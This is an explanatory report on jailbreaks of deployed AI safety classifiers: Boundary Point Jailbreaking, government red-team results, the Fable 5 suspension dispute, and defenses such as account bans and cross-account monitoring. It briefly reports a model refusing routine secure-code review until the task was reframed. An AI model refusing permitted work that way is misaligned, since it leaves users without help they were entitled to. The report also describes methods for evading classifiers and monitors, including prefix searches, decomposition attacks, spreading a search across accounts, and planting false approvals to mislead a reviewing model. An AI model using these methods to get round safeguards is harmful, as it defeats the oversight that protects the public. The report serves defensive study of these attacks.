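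They compared BPJ with two simpler methods. One tried random prefixes without learning from earlier attempts and never succeeded within the budget. The other used the noise levels but tested prefixes on randomly damaged questions instead of boundary points. It worked but took five times as long as BPJ on average, ranging from three to eight times depending on the question. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the noise, which makes the search possible, while boundary points make it much faster.

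The team didn't report these comparisons on the deployed systems. Boundary points might be more or less valuable against a classifier that is harder to beat, so the fivefold difference applies only to the small classifier.

More surprisingly, although each search targeted a single question, its prefixes also began to work on the rest of HarmBench, including unrelated subjects. This transfer improved over the course of the search, with occasional setbacks, so one question can be enough for an attacker to develop a universal jailbreak. Questions that took more queries to solve tended to produce prefixes that transferred better, though this pattern comes from only five questions. Nobody has established why the prefixes generalize so well, and Davies and colleagues list it as an open problem.

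### What the scores on deployed systems measure

In November 2025, the team ran BPJ against the biology safeguards of two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For Sonnet, the target was the version of Constitutional Classifiers in use on 27 November. The same classifiers protected the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, but Sonnet was faster and cheaper to query. For GPT-5, the target was the input classifier in use on 6 and 7 November.

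The team tested the finished prefixes on long, detailed questions about biological misuse that the search hadn't used. Each question had a rubric of specific technical details, and the score was based on how many of them the answer contained. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
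| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score, counting only attempts that returned an answer | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score per question within 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with follow-up prompting | 68% | – |
| Best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | – |

These percentages are average scores for the answers that came back, not attack success rates. An average of 25.5% means that those answers earned about a quarter of the available credit.

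The averages also leave out attempts that returned nothing because the classifier blocked them or the model refused. Davies and colleagues show in an appendix that including those attempts lowers the averages. If half of all attempts had returned nothing, for example, an average of 25.5% would drop to about 13%. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, gives the same averages without mentioning the exclusion.

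The best scores apply to an attacker who makes many attempts at each question and keeps the most detailed answer. An expert might be able to do that, but a novice may not know which of several answers is correct, so the average is closer to what the attack gives a novice. Follow-up prompting, such as asking the model again, matters more because it requires little skill and raised the average against Constitutional Classifiers from 25.5% to 68%, although each attempt then takes several queries.

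The two columns don't show that Anthropic's classifiers were stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while the team wrote a separate set to match OpenAI's policies. The protected models also differed, and the score depends partly on how much detail a model gives after its safeguards fail.

Anthropic confirmed to the team that BPJ would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-made attack. The abstract Davies and colleagues published with ICML, a machine learning conference, repeats the claim about Constitutional Classifiers but doesn't mention GPT-5.

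At these prices, a query cost about a twentieth of a cent against Anthropic's system and about half that against OpenAI's. The public sent a little over 300,000 chats during Anthropic's week-long demo in February 2025, and a single automated search used about twice as many messages. The comparison doesn't show which approach was more efficient, because the demo's participants faced an older version of the classifiers and different questions.

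### How the rest of the stack fell

BPJ beat only the classifiers. Davies and colleagues used a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the refusals of Claude and GPT-5 themselves, so the "fully automated" label applies only to the attack on the classifiers. The AI Security Institute says that jailbreaks for the main model are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. This is consistent with Anthropic's first bounty, where refusal training stopped few of the participants' prompts.

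This was a staged attack like STACK, but its parts were less likely to interfere with each other. In the test on Sonnet 4.5, every message during the search included the human-written jailbreak, so BPJ selected prefixes that worked alongside it. The search still measured only whether the exchange was blocked, not whether the answer was good.

McKenzie and colleagues had proposed making every refusal look the same, which hides the responsible layer only while the attacker still has more than one layer to beat. The order of the attack on Sonnet 4.5 weakened this defense, because a human-written jailbreak had already dealt with most of the model's own refusals. BPJ's only feedback was whether the response was a refusal, but the remaining refusals presumably came from the classifier.

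On Sonnet 4.5, the prefix had to keep both the question and the harmful answer from being blocked. A prefix in the user's message can affect how a classifier judges the answer only if the classifier also reads the message, or if the model copies the prefix into its answer. Success in this test therefore suggests that the target was an exchange classifier, which reads both, so the attacker's text can influence every judgment it makes.

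The successes provide little evidence about whether the model's refusals and the classifier tend to fail on the same messages, because the attackers beat them by different means. They do show that the attackers faced few layers of defense. A known trick got past the refusals, the companies had agreed not to ban the team's accounts, and only the classifier required a new method.

### Whether the jailbroken model stays capable

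Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of ability that ciphers and other attacks cause in a model. If all attacks strong enough to beat a good classifier also made the model much less capable, the classifier would give some protection even when it failed to block them.

BPJ was the automated attack that evaded Anthropic's exchange classifier with almost no jailbreak tax in the May 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. The researchers, all at Anthropic, ran their own search against the deployed classifiers and found 135 prefixes. They chose one at random for each test question so that the results wouldn't depend on a single lucky prefix.

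The evasion rates of 92% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from only 25 prompts. At 92%, 23 prompts got through, and the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 99%. Even an observed rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks in the study almost never got through, so the classifier did detect these prompts under ordinary conditions.

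An exchange counted as evasion if the classifier didn't block it, whether or not the answer was useful. To judge usefulness, the study used harmless multiple-choice questions. The attack reduced accuracy on these by less than 5% for all three models, and by about 2% for Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at maximum effort. The nearest competing attack, which presented the forbidden question as part of an official biosecurity exercise, evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%.

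Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prefix affects the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore it and answer normally. On Sonnet 4.5, prefixes that pushed the classifier's score very low reduced accuracy on difficult science questions no more than weaker prefixes did. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter classifier will force attackers to accept worse answers.

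Retained ability matters most in a long process, where a small loss at each step accumulates. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time gets all of them right 36% of the time. A jailbreak that cuts its accuracy per step by a third, as the complex ciphers in the study did, reduces that to about 0.01%. A 2% cut reduces it to about 24%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that errors are never corrected, but it shows why a developer might have relied on jailbreaks to weaken a model's abilities, and how little protection that offers against BPJ.

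The study's tests measured Claude's ability and not its willingness, because Claude had no reason to hold back on harmless questions. They therefore don't show that a jailbroken model gives full help. Davies and colleagues' scores depend on both ability and willingness, which may be why their average was only 25.5% before follow-up prompting. Zhu and colleagues describe their version of BPJ as a prefix alone, so their figures may omit any loss from the separate jailbreak that an attacker needs to overcome the model's refusals. That loss is probably small, since the stronger models usually lose less than 10% of their accuracy under attacks without ciphers. The effect on longer tasks is less certain, because the 40% loss in the study's preliminary test was an average over a selection of jailbreaks, not a figure for BPJ.

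### The developers' caveats

The $330 and $210 cover only the queries. Davies and colleagues spent months developing BPJ, and experienced engineers who tried to implement it from the public paper confirmed that doing so would take substantial further research. According to the AI Security Institute, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries, and BPJ doesn't show that they can now get through.

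The months of research only have to be done once, which partly weakens this caveat. The resulting prefix works on questions its creator never tried, so a skilled group could pass it to people who couldn't have made it. But sharing a prefix also makes it easier for the model's developer to obtain a copy and train against it.

The exemption from bans is the more important caveat. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that, under realistic conditions, many systems would ban an ordinary account that drew this many flags. Their result shows how the classifiers perform against an attacker who can keep trying. This is the right way to test a classifier, but it does not measure how the full service would respond.

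### Replications and possible fixes

The team told both companies about BPJ at least six weeks before publishing. Each company reproduced the attack with the institute's help and had developed countermeasures specific to BPJ by February 2026. The published accounts don't describe these countermeasures in detail. Zhu and colleagues' results from May show that the exchange classifier was still easy to evade when tested by itself. Either Anthropic's countermeasures hadn't fixed the classifier, or they operated elsewhere in the system.

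Anthropic's early experiments, which Davies and colleagues summarize, point to three changes that might make BPJ harder.

One option is to use probes, as in the design Anthropic announced in January 2026. Its experiments suggested that effective prefixes might be harder to find against probes. Zhu and colleagues' explanation of BPJ offers a plausible reason. If the prefix doesn't change how the model processes the question, the model's activations should still show that the question is harmful, even when a separate classifier no longer detects this. The probe and the classifier would then fail on different attacks, as layers in a stack should. This is only a hypothesis, and it concerns prefixes that an attacker found by searching against text classifiers. Bailey and colleagues broke probes on a small open model by optimizing against them directly, although with far more access than BPJ requires.

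Anthropic also found that training a classifier on successful BPJ prefixes may help it detect others it wasn't trained on. Such training should help most against reused prefixes. An attacker could run the search again on the retrained classifier, and Davies and colleagues don't report how many more queries that would take.

The remaining idea is to train two similar classifiers and choose between them at random for each request. Anthropic found that this may improve robustness even though BPJ can beat either one alone. It probably does little against a finished prefix, because a prefix that fools only one classifier still gets through half the time and the attacker can try again. It is more likely to help during the search, because BPJ relies on the same message always getting the same result. With two classifiers, a changed prefix might pass a boundary point because the change helped or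 because the other classifier happened to judge it. The attacker could repeat each query and average the results, but that would multiply the number of queries and flags. Davies and colleagues didn't test BPJ on classifiers with highly random decisions, so the size of that increase is unknown.

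## Expert tests of deployed models since mid-2025

Besides developing BPJ, the UK AI Security Institute attacks developers' complete safeguards, often before a model's release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. The answers they obtained were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

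The attacks took more work over time. The testers compared the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours and a new attack, and the institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a broad claim to rest on one attack against each of two unnamed systems. If discoveries arrive at random and both systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second attack takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

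$$P(T_2 \ge r\,T_1) = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

For $r = 42$, this is about 2%, so the second system was probably harder to break. But the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The clearer change is that a published trick was enough to break the first system, while an expert had to invent something to break the second.

Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the testers often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort each company put into its defenses.

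### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, in July 2025, and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute attacked the biology safeguards of both, starting in May. The testers had access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policies, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers and could disable individual safeguards to let them attack one part of the stack at a time.

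OpenAI reported fairly good results for the separate layers of ChatGPT agent's defenses. The model alone responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to break it. The topic classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning monitor behind it caught 84% of a set of hard cases. If the layers failed independently and these rates applied to the same attacks, about 2.4% of attacks would get through. But the rates came from different test sets, and the monitor's set included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

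VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, found seven universal exploits in all, and OpenAI made fixes before launch.

The UK institute's tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the errors and trained its monitors against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

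OpenAI reports that, near the end of the testing, developing a universal attack on the full stack of safeguards required sophisticated methods and triggered many moderation flags. Its account does not say how many hours the later attacks took. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. They seemed useless at first because other protections blocked their use, but CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Any test that examines one layer at a time risks the same mistake CAISI made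 when it first assessed the two flaws separately.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The 2026 tests with published jailbreak times concern cybersecurity, where safeguards have performed worse. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic sessions. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

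For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the activation classifiers described earlier and set its cyber safeguards to block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless confirms that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours, in every round of testing up to the launch in July 2026. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

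Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy, and each classifier's decision as it was made. This information lets an attacker work on one layer at a time, as STACK does. "Within hours" is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need, but it does show that a well-informed expert could quickly find weaknesses in the stack.

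These results also weaken one of OpenAI's arguments for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would face a rapidly growing amount of work. In one example, OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak it found solved 83.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, almost exactly the model's score without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%.

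Only about 12% of the otherwise solvable tasks could therefore be completed with the safeguards in place. An attack with a 98% chance of passing each check would have a similar success rate if each task involved 100 independent checks, because $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. Long tasks give a defender many chances to stop an imperfect attack, but they protect much less against one that almost never fails a check. UK AISI found jailbreaks that kept working throughout long tasks.

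Biology may be better defended than cyber. In OpenAI's offline tests, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of difficult biology cases and 80.6% of difficult cyber cases. The two sets of cases aren't matched, but the difference fits the UK institute's earlier observation that biology is easier to protect, partly because fewer ordinary users ask questions that resemble dangerous ones.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

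Anthropic reports a better result for Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic staff were among those who attacked the safeguards before the June launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak by June 12. The company says the testing totaled thousands of hours, while CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives Anthropic's figure as 1,000.

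By the same arithmetic as for the bounties, finding nothing in 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5 is compatible with an average of one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. The single six-hour break of GPT-5.5 is compatible with an average of one per 1.6 to about 240 hours. Taken literally, these figures make Fable 5 the harder target, but its total combines hours from testers of different skill, and a few experienced testers with full sight of the classifiers may achieve many times more per hour than ordinary testers. Fable 5 also blocks an unusually large share of harmless security work, which leaves attackers fewer options.

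The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra described earlier measured how often the model refused biology requests and how often planted injections succeeded. Neither result can be used to estimate how many hours an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

| System | Subject | Universal jailbreaks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biology | One in 10 minutes, from a public technique | – |
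| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | One in over 7 hours, newly developed | – |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology | Seven before launch | OpenAI made fixes before launch |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | One in 6 hours | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Some in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked to mitigate the reported attacks |
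| Claude Fable 5 | Mainly cybersecurity | None by the end of June 2026 | Testing continued |

### Why hours to a first break are hard to compare

The biology figures in the table suggest that safeguards improved somewhat up to late 2025. The two GPT rows for cybersecurity show no clear gain in the time an expert needs, even though OpenAI had added safeguards between the two models. Because the table switches from biology to cybersecurity halfway down, the two sets of results don't establish that safeguards improved in 2025 and then stopped improving.

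OpenAI notes that its regular outside testers build up knowledge of its policies and safeguards from one model to the next. UK AISI had been working on OpenAI's stack for a year by the time it attacked GPT-5.6. If a stack became twice as hard to break while the testers became twice as fast, breaking it would take the same number of hours.

Testers' access also expanded. OpenAI describes what it showed private testers of GPT-5.6, including the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels, as unprecedented. More access should shorten the time to a break even when the safeguards are better. Conversely, a company could report more hours to a first break just by showing testers less.

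Four private organizations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. It also added protections against the best jailbreak from its automated search, after which that jailbreak's success rate on CyberGym fell from 10.0% to 0%. These fixes help users, but a retest with a known attack is a static test that measures only whether the patch works. Measuring the time to the next successful attack requires a new attempt on the patched system. UK AISI made several such attempts and succeeded in every round, which is better evidence about the stack's robustness than the 0% result.

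Counts of expert hours also leave out computing, such as OpenAI's 700,000 chip-hours. BPJ needed little human attention once it was running. As more of the search moves to machines, expert hours will become a worse measure of how hard a system is to break.

A more useful series of tests would keep the subject, access, budget and definition of success the same, and have both experienced and new testers attack each release. It would also report every successful attack, not only the first, and the time since the previous fix.

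### The continuing bounties

Bounties bring in people who haven't spent months on one company's safeguards. OpenAI opened one for ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards in July 2025 and chose participants by invitation and application. Participants had to get the agent to answer a series of questions using a single jailbreak strategy, much as in Anthropic's challenges. OpenAI ran further biology bounties for GPT-5 in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July 2026 it started a private program that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.

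Participants work under nondisclosure terms, so outsiders learn the results of these programs only if OpenAI publishes them. The size of a reward gives little indication of how hard a system is to break. Readers also need at least the number of active participants, the hours they worked, the thresholds in use and the number of successful attacks, including those the company has since fixed. Anthropic published most of this for its first bounty and its public demo in 2025, but its continuing bounty on HackerOne has the disclosure restrictions described earlier.

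Secrecy is less of a problem for expert tests than for bounties. OpenAI's system card withholds the details of UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 but reports that the institute succeeded in every round. A company could report a bounty's outcome the same way without helping attackers.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic announced a separate HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. One such jailbreak had already contributed to the model's removal from the market.

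### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials two days after the release about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

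On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about the hours before the order. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't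 establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon's researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the findings at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. In a report by *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), she explains that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as fixing the code. The researchers then did further steps by hand.

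Anthropic called this a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak, and people disputed the label from opposite directions. Moussouris and other security professionals thought it overstated what had happened. She argued that defenders need a model that finds flaws, fixes them and tests the fixes, so the model had worked as intended and nobody had bypassed anything. Dozens of practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

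Administration officials thought Anthropic was taking the problem too lightly. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon was mainly concerned about the model's ability to write proofs of concept, which is demonstration code that helps security teams understand a flaw but that attackers can adapt. These objections concern the jailbreak's severity, and neither Sacks's account nor the officials' comments to Axios describe it as universal.

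Anthropic's strongest evidence is that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. This shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have obtained from other models.

This result doesn't settle how much the technique could have unlocked. The code contained known and fairly simple flaws, so even a complete bypass would have produced results that weaker models could match. Testing the limit would require using the technique on hard targets where only a Mythos-class model succeeds, and on other kinds of offensive work. Anthropic says the technique gave access to one borderline behavior, inside its classifiers' safety margin. That supports the view that the bypass was narrow, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

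During the June 12 calls, Anthropic officials argued that the finding didn't show a flaw in the company's safety systems. By June 30, Anthropic was describing a bypass of those systems. By then it had also worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

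Both sides say the jailbreak triggered the suspension, but its technical severity can't fully explain the response. Relations were already poor after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, though Sacks denied any connection. An official also told Axios that the government saw Mythos as more capable than any other model on the market, so it may have considered even a limited bypass serious because of what the model could do.

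The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, when Sobhan (2026) reported the decision in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The new classifier blocks a technique that, in Anthropic's view, had only ever helped with routine defensive work, and it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

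## Monitoring accounts and request patterns

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak usually fails many times before succeeding, and the provider can keep a record of those failures. Batch-level monitoring uses that record to look for attacks in patterns across many requests or accounts, unlike a classifier that judges one exchange at a time. Davies and colleagues recommend this monitoring against Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) because the search triggers so many flags. The AI Security Institute adds that better classifiers may not be enough, since BPJ is a general method that an attacker can run again on the improved classifiers.

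The provider counts the flags on each account and tries to link accounts that belong to the same person, using signals such as timing, payment and network routing. It suspends or bans accounts that look abusive. People or language models also search stored traffic for attacks that got through, and the provider trains its classifiers on what they find.

### How bans raise the cost of a search

Suppose a search draws $F$ flags in total and the provider bans an account after $k$ flags. The attacker then needs about $F/k$ accounts. Davies and colleagues report 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers but don't report how many drew flags. If half of them did, and the provider banned accounts after 50 flags, the attacker would need

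$$\frac{F}{k} = \frac{330{,}000}{50} = 6{,}600 \text{ accounts}.$$

If each new account cost $5 in fees and effort, the accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times the $330 that the queries cost. The share of flagged queries, the ban threshold and the price of an account are assumptions.

If bans are slow, the attacker needs far fewer accounts than estimated. If an automated search draws one flag per second and a ban takes an hour to take effect, each account can absorb 3,650 flags instead of 50, and the attacker needs only about 90 accounts. Letting old flags expire also helps the attacker. If the count reset every day, someone with 100 accounts could stay just below the limit and finish the search in a little over two months without losing any of them. A more efficient search would reduce $F$.

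Other changes would make the search harder. A provider that links a new account to a banned one can close the new account after a few flags. Retraining the classifier during the search may also undo some of the attacker's progress.

Lowering $k$ also gets more harmless users banned. Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so a person who sends 10,000 ordinary messages can expect about five flags. If flags arrive at random, a ban after five would hit 56% of such users, while a ban after 20 would hit fewer than one in a million. In practice, flags fall mostly on people in certain professions. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary chemistry conversations, and at that rate a chemist would reach 20 flags after about 600 of them. A provider can protect the chemist by having someone review the account before banning it, but an automated attacker can exploit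 the delay.

### Attacks that draw few flags

The calculation assumes that the attacker searches on the target, but the transfer version of STACK does most of its searching on substitute classifiers. Even if choosing among the finished candidates took 1,000 messages and all of them were flagged, the attacker would need 20 accounts under a limit of 50 flags per account.

A shared jailbreak draws even fewer flags per person. Zhu and colleagues found that BPJ prefixes evaded Anthropic's exchange classifier at least 92% of the time. Someone who received such a prefix and asked 100 questions would draw about eight flags at most, far below the assumed limit. Banning the person who found the prefix would not stop the people who received it.

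But sharing a jailbreak leaves a different trace, because the same text then arrives from many accounts. The provider can search stored traffic for that text, or learn of it from someone who saw it in public. One stated aim of Anthropic's continuing bounty is to give people one legitimate channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks. Once the provider has a copy, the outcome depends on how quickly and broadly it can block the method.

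### Updating classifiers after an attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples such an update needs. The researchers gave the defense one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, role instructions and conversations that escalate over several turns. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on these imitations and a set of harmless chats.

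Averaged over three models of that period, the update reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of variants the defense hadn't encountered, such as a cipher attack that used a different code, by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the classifier on the full set of imitations, 1.3% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 12% when they trained it only on copies of the original examples. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

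Peng and colleagues fixed the variants in advance, so this was still a static test. Nobody searched for a new jailbreak against the updated classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers who know the update method might exploit its quirks. They also assumed that the provider could recognize a successful jailbreak after sending the answer. That assumption is reasonable for a jailbreak that thousands of people use, but much less so for one that a single group keeps secret.

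The effectiveness of rapid response also depends on the kind of harm. It works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider may fix the weakness before the attacker has finished. If one answer is enough, as it can be with a software exploit, the fix comes too late.

Later work has tried to make updates faster. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that keeps a memory of past attacks, stored as a language model's internal activations, and compares new messages with them. It adds new attacks to the memory after processing them, so it can adapt during use.

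There is little evidence on how quickly companies patch real systems. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT agent's hijacking flaw within one business day, Anthropic had a classifier against the Fable 5 technique in less than three weeks, and both companies had countermeasures to BPJ within about three months. In each case someone outside the company had reported the attack, so these figures leave out the time a company would need to notice an unreported attack, which could easily be the longest part of the response.

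### Defenses that remember past queries

Some attackers avoid flags by splitting a forbidden task into questions that look harmless, then combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a decomposition attack and tests it on 50 difficult biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weaker model split up the questions and assembled the answers, the share rose to 50.6%. The best of four conventional jailbreaks reached 18.7%. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers would have been guesses.

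A monitor is more likely to catch such an attack if it can consider a user's whole history. The simplest design reads only the most recent queries, but an attacker can push the suspicious ones out of view by sending many harmless ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and had a language model judge them together. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random harmless user, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 when it judged single prompts to 0.86 when it judged users. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless queries could still drive up the false positive rate. Researchers had earlier built defenses for image classifiers that also remembered past queries, and others broke those too.

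A per-user memory also fails if the attacker uses many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers targeted thirty victims around the world and used outside software to divide the work into small tasks for Claude that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Such disclosures are good evidence that reviewing stored traffic can find real misuse that single-exchange checks miss. But they cover only the campaigns a company found, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

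The 2026 team built and measured its own distributed attack. A freely available model, gpt-oss-120b, split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering tasks and passed them to separate copies of GPT-5.2. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but up to 40% with the copies' help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught the attack only about 20% of the time at modest false positive rates.

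The team's own monitor compares conversations across accounts as they arrive. It first gives each request a suspicion score and converts it into a vector $e_t$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the most similar of the existing clusters, whose centers are $c_1, \dots, c_M$:

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j} \, \langle e_t, c_j \rangle.$$

A request that isn't similar enough to any existing cluster starts a new one. When a cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together and assesses whether they belong to an attack. A request that is suspicious by itself can trigger the same review. The review is slow but rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

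The researchers hid attack campaigns in simulated traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
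| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped, but it would mean refusing 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in the background sample. That rate, 1.47%, is about 30 times the rate in Anthropic's deployed-traffic test and too high for any provider. Real attacks are also probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless background grew. A provider could instead use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review, so that false alarms would do less harm.

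Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that changing vocabulary could split one campaign across several clusters, and the team revised the design in response. Some of them also planted false classifier results and approvals in their messages to mislead the language model that does the final review. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions and missed it in the other 18%. A monitoring layer that reads the attacker's text can therefore share a weakness with the classifiers it is supposed to back up.

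More encouragingly, the monitor also flagged ordinary jailbreaks, which the team had not designed it to catch. People developing a jailbreak kept reusing variants of it, even after switching user IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. This supports the main argument for batch-level monitoring, at least against attackers who work by hand.

BPJ should be easier to notice than these attackers, because it sends huge numbers of similar prefixes followed by garbled questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one way to detect such a stream, although it concerns attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers. The detector compares the overall distribution of a window of recent queries with that of past harmless traffic, and raises an alarm if the distance between them is larger than harmless windows normally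 produce. It worked on fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, including windows that mixed several users. Setting the threshold required no examples of the attack, which would be an advantage against a new search method, but success against model copying is only indirect evidence that the detector would catch BPJ.

### When the provider can't link accounts

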